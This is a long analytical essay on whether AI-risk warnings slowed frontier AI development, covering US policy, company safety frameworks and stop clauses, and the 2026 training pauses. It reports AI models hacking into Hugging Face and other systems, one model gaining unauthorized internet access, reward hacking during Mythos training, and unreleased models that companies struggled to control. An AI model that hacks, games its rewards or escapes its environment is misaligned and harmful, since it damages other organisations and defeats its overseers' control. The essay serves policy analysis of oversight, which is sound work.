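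He signed a weaker version on June 2. The draft had let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before its developer gave it to other trusted partners, and some in the industry wanted 14. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the final order allows 30. The review is voluntary, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the order gave the government no official role in approving releases.

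The order applies to "covered frontier models", which the National Security Agency identifies with a classified test of hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the arrangement because the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order's threshold depends on what a model can do, whereas the state and European laws mainly use the amount of computation used to train it. That makes it harder for a developer to avoid review by building a dangerous model with little computation, but also harder to know in advance whether a model will need review.

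Within two weeks, the government went well beyond its voluntary order. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos or Fable, a related model it had just released to the public. Anthropic cut off nearly all its customers, presumably because it could not check everyone's nationality. About two weeks later, the government let some trusted American companies use Mythos again, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic's models were back by July 3, after negotiations described in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), but it was still unclear when allied countries would get them.

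OpenAI also had to delay the general release of its next model, GPT-5.6, after the White House asked it in late June to limit the model to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and said it hoped to make the model generally available within weeks, according to Fortune (2026). A week later the wider release was still on hold.

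Warnings about AI's dangers led a government, in a sense, to hold back frontier models for several weeks, but risk advocates can claim only part of the credit. Their warnings had not moved the administration in 2025, and officials acted once a model could break into computers. The government would probably have noticed such a model even if nobody had written about extinction. Anthropic made the danger hard to ignore by describing it publicly and restricting its own product, and advocates had spent years proposing that governments test models before release. Advocates probably had more influence on what officials did than on when they acted.

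The restrictions had an even smaller effect on frontier development, because Anthropic and OpenAI had finished these models and could keep using them to build the next ones. The companies lost revenue and some senior staff time. Axios reported that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, held technical discussions with the government, and that OpenAI was in daily talks about GPT-5.6. A few weeks of this might delay a later model by days, but neither company is known to have stopped a training run because of it.

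Supporters of regulation were also unhappy with how the government had acted. Brad Carson, who heads Public First, a political committee that favors AI safety rules, thought it was right to recall dangerous products but wanted it done openly and fairly. The voluntary framework has not met that demand. The administration finished it by August 1 and showed it only to selected companies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

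The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating AI companies under its existing consumer protection power over unfair or deceptive practices, which applies regardless of a model's size. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Anthropic has said the inquiry could force it to change how it designs its models, but the inquiry has not yet delayed a model.

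### The backlash

Opposition to safety rules grew alongside the warnings, partly in response to them. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022 and was named as a play on effective altruism, holds that people should develop technology as fast as possible. The best-known statement of this view, Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), argues that AI will save lives, so slowing it down causes deaths, which it compares to murder.

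The argument has some force. If AI could cure a disease a year sooner, a rule that delayed the cure would lead to many deaths, even though nobody could identify the victims. But the argument holds only if AI doesn't cause a catastrophe first, which is the point in dispute. It is also a poor objection to SB 53 or RAISE, since neither law requires anyone to delay development.

The movement's ideas soon attracted political funding. In August 2025, Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favored strict state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator behind the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to Carson's side in February 2026, so the AI industry was then funding both sides.

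The opponents' main legislative goal has been to override the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the department joined a lawsuit by Musk's xAI against Colorado over its law on algorithmic discrimination. That law has little to do with catastrophic risk, but a federal victory might discourage other states from regulating AI at all.

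In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a milder draft bill with federal rules that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. For advocates, a federal law would be worth the loss of the state laws if it were stricter than they are, and the state laws are not very strict.

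Sacks also criticized the delays that summer. After the government restricted GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's models, he wrote that Trump had been right a year earlier to call for winning the AI race through innovation, and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). His earlier intervention had cut the June order's review period by two-thirds, but Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works at BGR, thought Sacks "lost the war" because Trump signed much the same document anyway.

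If the warnings provoked the backlash, they are partly responsible for its effects. A movement that defines itself against effective altruism would not exist in the same form without effective altruists, and some of the donations would not have been made. But investors in AI had many other reasons to oppose regulation, and Trump's administration wanted to deregulate most industries. The backlash has mainly removed or weakened rules that were not delaying anything, so its direct effect on the speed of AI development is probably small too.

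### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

Critics also say safety rules protect the companies that already lead. A license or a safety test may cost a large company and a start-up the same amount, but only the large one can easily afford it. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. Altman gave the charge some support in May 2023, when he asked the Senate to license the most powerful models. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

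Andreessen made a subtler version of the charge in a 2023 essay, using an old story about the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they could sell illegal liquor. In his analogy, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are AI executives who want protection from competition. The theory allows for sincere warnings, so evidence that advocates are sincere does not refute it.

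The advocates' better answer is that a start-up could ignore both SB 53 and SB 1047 until it grew large. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and SB 1047 would have exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train. The large companies also don't act as if they expect to benefit from regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Brockman helped pay for a campaign against state rules. Anthropic is the main exception, but the government has restricted its models more severely than anyone else's, which suggests that it has not captured the regulator.

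The charge is stronger against rules that require approval. Amodei now proposes mandatory outside testing above a computing threshold and would let the government block dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airplane. Anthropic already has staff who do such tests and could meet the standard more easily than most newcomers. Rules that hold developers responsible for what others do with their models also fall hardest on companies that release models for anyone to modify, since those companies cannot withdraw copies already downloaded.

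The secret White House framework is perhaps the best current example of an advantage for incumbents. More than 25 organizations, including some that favor strong safety rules, asked the administration to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) explains that smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview, while larger companies knew what the reviewers would ask for. Publishing the framework would remove much of the advantage without weakening the review.

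Even if the critics are right, the rules would not necessarily speed up AI. A rule that kept new companies out would make the leaders richer but give them less reason to hurry. It would slow the companies behind the frontier first, and nobody has shown that any existing rule has done even that.

### Congress after the midterms

Congress has not passed a law regulating frontier models. The clearest case of a warning leading to a federal bill came in September 2026, when senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) relays a report, based on unnamed people who knew about the negotiations, that an Anthropic researcher's resignation over fears about AI had largely motivated the bill. Recent cyberattacks had also alarmed legislators. On September 29, less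 than three weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election.

A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, has not become law either. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) said in July that the bill could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. If it doesn't pass in the last weeks of this Congress, it will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in January.

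Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and AI has become an issue in the contest to lead them in the Senate. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer, wants to require independent evaluations of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*. Schumer had a chance to pass an AI law in 2023, when he was majority leader. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, fault him for conducting much of the Senate's work on AI in private.

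The new majority will still struggle to pass anything strict. Democrats could have as many as 56 of the Senate's 100 seats, but most bills need 60 votes to advance, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) therefore expects that only light regulation could get past Trump. That may underestimate how far Trump has moved, since his administration held back three models in June. But signing a law that obliges him to restrict models would go further than restricting them when he chooses.

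In a November 19 letter, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked Senators Schumer and Van Hollen to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without people in control (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). This proposal would do the most to slow frontier AI development. Nearly every rule adopted so far concerns what a company must disclose or when it may release a finished model, while this ban would limit how companies build the next one. Hickenlooper has not said which uses of AI in research would be banned, and a bill would have to specify them before anyone could enforce it.

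## Company promises and held-back models

California can now fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework, so the wording of these frameworks matters. In the earliest ones, companies promised more than any American law has required. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and each described conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. The companies made these promises because they took warnings of catastrophe seriously, or wanted to look as if they did. Either way, risk advocacy deserves much of the credit for any delay the frameworks caused.

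### How a framework is meant to slow a company

A company first names a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The company tests its new models for that capability, and someone decides whether a model has it. If it does, the company's policy calls for particular safeguards, and the company waits until they are ready.

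Anthropic went through these steps in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. After testing, the company could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with such weapons, so it launched the model with filters that block those requests and with tighter security against theft. The safeguards were ready in time because Anthropic had been preparing them for months. The threat of a delay is supposed to push companies to do their safety work early, so a successful framework may cause no visible delay.

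Any of the steps can fail, starting with the threshold, which a company sets for its own models and can change. Anthropic's first framework required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company decided, perhaps rightly, that this ability did not need those safeguards at the level it had originally considered, and it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that only led to more testing.

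Tests can make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic (2026) admits in its public policy log that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Companies can also rush tests. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date.

Someone then has to judge the results, and executives have to listen. When Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, it conceded that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. According to a New York Times investigation described in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside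 systems. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

A company can also loosen its safeguards. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated employees trying to steal a model. Eight days later, Anthropic applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that few employees could manage such a theft and that the main danger came from large numbers of outside users. But because of the timing, the company had an easier standard to meet for Opus 4.

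The last step, the delay, depends almost entirely on goodwill. In *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal, Alaga and Schuett pointed out that by default nobody can make a developer stop. They proposed that when a model fails a test at one company, all the others should also halt work on similar models, since otherwise they would carry on. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that a laboratory should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But companies that agree to stop work together may be breaking antitrust law, and no such scheme exists.

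### What became of the stop clauses

Anthropic wrote that its original framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Many people took this literally. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast.

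Anthropic dropped the clause on February 24, 2026. It cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

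The argument is serious, but the policy also says that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise before it had to do so to avoid losing to a reckless competitor.

Two of Anthropic's firm promises to delay remain, and both depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a company with poor safeguards. Amodei says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so that race is probably the most likely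 case. Under the policy, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it is not obliged to.

One threshold in Anthropic's new policy is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that AI itself plausibly helped cause. Anthropic clarified this definition in April and narrowed it on July 8. The threshold would no longer count as crossed if AI was making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace was steady or slowing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later calculated from an unredacted Anthropic report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the researchers involved leaned toward thinking it had not.

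Anthropic may have narrowed the definition to avoid crossing the threshold, but soon afterward, on November 10, it told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. This did not trigger an automatic delay. The policy calls for better security research, logs of all important AI development, and reports that outsiders review. Anthropic's previous policy, in force until February, would have required much stronger safeguards for a model capable of such an acceleration, and a halt to training if they weren't ready. Anthropic did postpone its next big training run that month, but it called the decision proactive.

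OpenAI has changed its clause too. Its 2023 framework barred it from releasing a model that it still rated "high" risk after adding safeguards, and from further developing one it rated "critical". The April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a model with a critical capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection.

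In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated a model critical for the first time. Given the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and had released the model by November. The rating probably caused some delay. The new monitoring alone added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. But as that title indicates, OpenAI was changing the rules while applying them.

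In its first framework, Google DeepMind said it would put a model on hold, or take other precautions, if the model approached a dangerous level before safeguards were ready. By February 2025, it said only that its response might include a hold. DeepMind also said its adoption of the framework could depend on whether others in the field did something similar.

Amodei's theory of how companies influence one another makes Anthropic's retreat look more important. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take much more interest in it. The order in which the first three frameworks appeared fits this account. But if a company can spread a promise by making it, abandoning the promise can probably weaken it elsewhere too. According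 to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders decided after the February rewrite that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

### Promises made together

A joint promise ought to solve the problem Anthropic described, because no company that keeps it has to stop alone. AI companies have made four prominent joint promises.

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. They agreed to test models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. They also agreed to label AI-generated content and publish their models' limitations. None of the commitments limited how fast they could build new models. A company could run the tests, report alarming results, and still release the model without breaking its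 commitment on testing.

Nine more companies signed over the next year. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was 53%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Those zeros may exaggerate the problem, since a company that protects its weights well has good reason not to explain how.

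In May 2024, 16 companies made a much stronger promise at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, to say what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is the only one of the four joint promises that could stop a training run. Anthropic signed it, but the company's current policy is hard to reconcile with it.

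However, each company sets its own limit, and few limits are precise enough to tell whether the company has broken them. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit, using 65 criteria based on how other safety-critical industries manage risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best practice from every framework would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies had specified a capability that would make them pause development. The test was strict, but it covered only what the frameworks said, and a company might behave better or worse than its documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model, and 60 British legislators accused it of breaking the Seoul promise.

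On September 29, 2026, leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee oversees the whole process. The first layer is meant to stop models from hacking into other systems, as several of the signers' models had recently done. Those incidents probably did more to bring about the accord than decades of warnings.

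The accord contains no request to slow AI development. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalties in it and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Amodei signed but called it only "a start". The accord could still delay a model if an auditor found a serious problem and persuaded a company's board to wait.

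The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, so even a strict limit on development speed in the agreement would not have covered two of the largest American developers or any of their Chinese competitors.

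### Models that companies held back

Companies have been more willing to delay releasing a finished model than to promise they would stop training one. OpenAI was the first to delay a release, with GPT-2, an early language model it announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published a small version and withheld the full one. It released the full model in November, almost nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

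By then, two graduate students at Brown University had published their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The hold thus delayed imitators by about six months. It didn't stop OpenAI from building on what it had learned, and GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020. The hold may even have helped the company, because headlines about an AI too dangerous to release gave GPT-2 publicity that few research projects get. This is perhaps the best example of a warning that worked as an advertisement, though the warning came from the developer itself.

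OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and said it spent six months making the model safer before releasing it. More than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behavior, and the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. Some of these testers came from the community that had been warning about AI, so risk advocacy probably lengthened the delay. But the same work made GPT-4 more useful and reliable, and OpenAI would have needed several months to turn it into a product anyway. During those months it released ChatGPT, which ran on an older model.

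Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It used Claude for safety research instead of selling it, worried that a release would make other companies hurry. It opened Claude to the public in March 2023, after holding it back for nearly a year.

Of all the decisions to hold back a model, this one is the most likely to have slowed frontier development. ChatGPT set off the race, and Anthropic could have released a similar product a few months earlier. The decision was also almost entirely due to the founders' fear of AI, since a start-up normally wants customers as soon as it has something to sell. But Anthropic was little known in 2022, and a product offered mainly to businesses might not have caused the same excitement. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI. At most, Anthropic delayed the race by the months between the summer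 of 2022 and ChatGPT's release that November.

Claude Mythos was different because there was clear evidence that the model could do harm. In October 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had held it back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He was answering Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had accused Anthropic of caring mainly about winning the race to superintelligence. According to *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange from 凤凰网, Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model by February and released one to the public in June, when its safeguards against hacking were ready.

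The delay gave the organizations with early access time to fix flaws before attackers could use a similar model to find them. Anthropic probably lost a good deal of revenue and some of its lead over competitors. The company delayed mainly because of its own worries about safety, though any sensible company might have hesitated to sell such a tool to strangers. The delay applied only to outside access, since Anthropic had the model throughout.

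### Using a model without releasing it

Holding back a model slows public use, revenue, and imitation by competitors, who can't study the model or train their own on its answers. This can slow the frontier a little, because revenue pays for chips and a company that sees a rival's new product may speed up its own plans. But the developer can still use the model to write code, run experiments and generate training data for the next one. If AI does much of the work of building better AI, the frontier could move as fast as ever while the public has no access to the best models. One of Calvin's complaints was that Claude had already taken over 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development tasks.

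For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates among staff at the leading AI companies. They described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies had struggled to control in internal tests. Some insiders want to keep future frontier models inside the companies and offer the public only narrower products. Others want to stop training new frontier models.

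These two proposals sound similar but would affect development very differently. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. Companies could use the same abilities for AI research. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models were responsible for some of the worst incidents of 2026, including the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

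On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic disclosed the postponed training run in the same announcement. Its shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, so investors evidently did not expect the pause to do the company much harm.

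The companies have begun to write rules that apply before a model is released. DeepMind said in September 2025 that it would review the safety of some large internal uses of its models, as it already did for public launches. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In October, Anthropic said that rules against releasing dangerous models might need a companion policy on the pace of research. It plans to have one by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

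Anthropic's most specific promise about internal use, made as a trial, is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. If Anthropic trained a frontier-advancing model every four months, a two-week wait would take up about a tenth of each cycle. The actual delay would be shorter, because its researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

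## The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped training some of their most advanced models for safety reasons, something no major company had agreed to do in 2023. No government ordered them to stop, and neither company made its pause depend on the other's. These pauses are the best direct evidence that fear of AI has slowed its development.

But the pauses were short and partial, and most of them came after the companies' own models had misbehaved, in some cases by breaking into other organizations' computers. A company might well pause training after an accident like that even if nobody had predicted a catastrophe.

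### What stopped and for how long

OpenAI's first pauses came right after its models broke into Hugging Face, an incident it disclosed in July. It shut off its most advanced models in research projects where they could run code or reach the internet, then let the projects resume one at a time as it secured them. The main public record is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18.

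OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold so that smaller runs could first provide more evidence that its models behave as intended. OpenAI has not given the dates of the two-week pause. The public first heard of a slowdown on August 7, when Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work on Astra. OpenAI had just concluded that the model might be capable of very dangerous cyberattacks.

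On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But on August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks after learning that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Most of this training had resumed by then, so the pause had almost certainly begun before Anthropic suggested that its guardrails were sufficient.

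The same post disclosed two earlier interruptions. In February, Anthropic threw out three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks, a problem known as reward hacking. In April, it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month because it was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the existing tasks as faulty and restored them only after fixing them.

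OpenAI paused training again in September, after an internal research model briefly gained limited access to the internet. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed reinforcement learning on October 1, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days, so it began on about September 20. KSL dates the incident to September 2, but that is probably a mistake unless OpenAI waited more than two weeks to respond. OpenAI described its new security measures on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

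On November 30, Amodei disclosed a longer delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the company wanted time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. He said no particular incident prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic also began its trial of a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build stronger ones.

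| Company | What stopped | Dates in 2026 | Length | Stated reason | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview, which went back to an earlier point | February | Three days of training lost | Reward hacking | Resumed |
| Anthropic | Changes to reinforcement learning tasks | April | About a month | Faulty tasks and overloaded checks | Over |
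| OpenAI | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | From the Hugging Face breach | Different for each project | The breach | Some resumed by August 18; the rest unclear |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Before August 18 | Two weeks | Stronger security and monitoring | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by August 18 | Unknown | More evidence of alignment | Unknown |
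| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | About August | Several weeks | Incidents during security tests | Mostly resumed by August 31 |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | About September 20 to October 1 | 11 days | A model's unauthorized internet access | Resumed |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January 2027 | At least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment | Still postponed |
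| Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to help build stronger ones | After training each such model | 14 days | A first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself | On trial |

It is unclear whether OpenAI ever resumed its largest run. The October restart covered reinforcement learning on OpenAI's frontier models, which might include that run, but KSL's report doesn't mention the run, and OpenAI is not known to have announced its start. The company may have begun it quietly, replaced it with a different run, or left it on hold. A long suspension of this run could delay the frontier more than all of OpenAI's other pauses combined.

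The lengths in the table cannot be added together because OpenAI's two-week pause and its suspended run overlapped, and Anthropic's April freeze stopped changes to the training tasks, not necessarily the training itself. As far as OpenAI's announcement shows, none of its August measures paused pretraining. Other companies may also have paused training without telling anyone, since both OpenAI and Anthropic usually disclosed their pauses weeks after they began.

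Google, Meta and xAI have also had delayed models, but they are not in the table because the reported reasons were disappointing performance or infrastructure problems rather than warnings about catastrophe.

### The campaign for pacing

Calls within the industry to slow down had been growing before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In June, Anthropic proposed a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modeled on arms-control agreements on nuclear missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the company meant it. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, he said he thought Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead".

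In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies within hours, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

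The signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI that automates AI research, a more modest request than a slowdown. They thought society might soon need a way to gain time, but that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Within weeks, OpenAI had unilaterally stopped part of its work for a short time.

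"Pacing" means deliberately slowing frontier development without halting it, so the term suited companies that did not want to promise a stop. It can cover anything from a delayed release to an international treaty. In August, Anthropic distinguished pacing within a company, which is a series of decisions to put safety ahead of speed, from pacing across the industry, which requires rules that everyone can check. The pauses in the table are all examples of pacing within a company.

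Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. As he later summarized it, he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access employees have, and that democratic governments work with the industry to control the pace of AI. He also wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay the same day.

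That was a big change from 2023, when Musk was the only one of the four to sign the letter asking for a pause. But the endorsements required no sacrifice, and neither Google DeepMind nor xAI is known to have stopped a training run afterward. OpenAI stopped one that month, but for a separate reason.

In the second essay, published with the news of Anthropic's delay, Amodei suggested that governments should be able to block the training, as well as the release, of models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. OpenAI's leaders proposed their own system of limits the same day. Amodei still opposes a general stop, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

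Some people in the industry thought the July statement had directly caused the August pauses. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked "Pacing the frontier success story?" in a post quoted by Nolan. The statement probably helped, since the people with authority to stop a training run had just said publicly that they might need to. But OpenAI shut off some of its research immediately after the breach, and would likely have done so without the statement. Roon also hoped that companies would act next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

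### Whether the incidents would have been enough

A company whose software breaks into someone else's computers has ordinary reasons to switch it off. It could face lawsuits, criminal investigations and angry customers, and it can't safely continue until it knows what went wrong. These reasons don't depend on concern about existential risk. A carmaker would also stop a test if its cars kept leaving the track. OpenAI's emergency measures after the Hugging Face breach and its 11-day pause in September both look like this kind of response.

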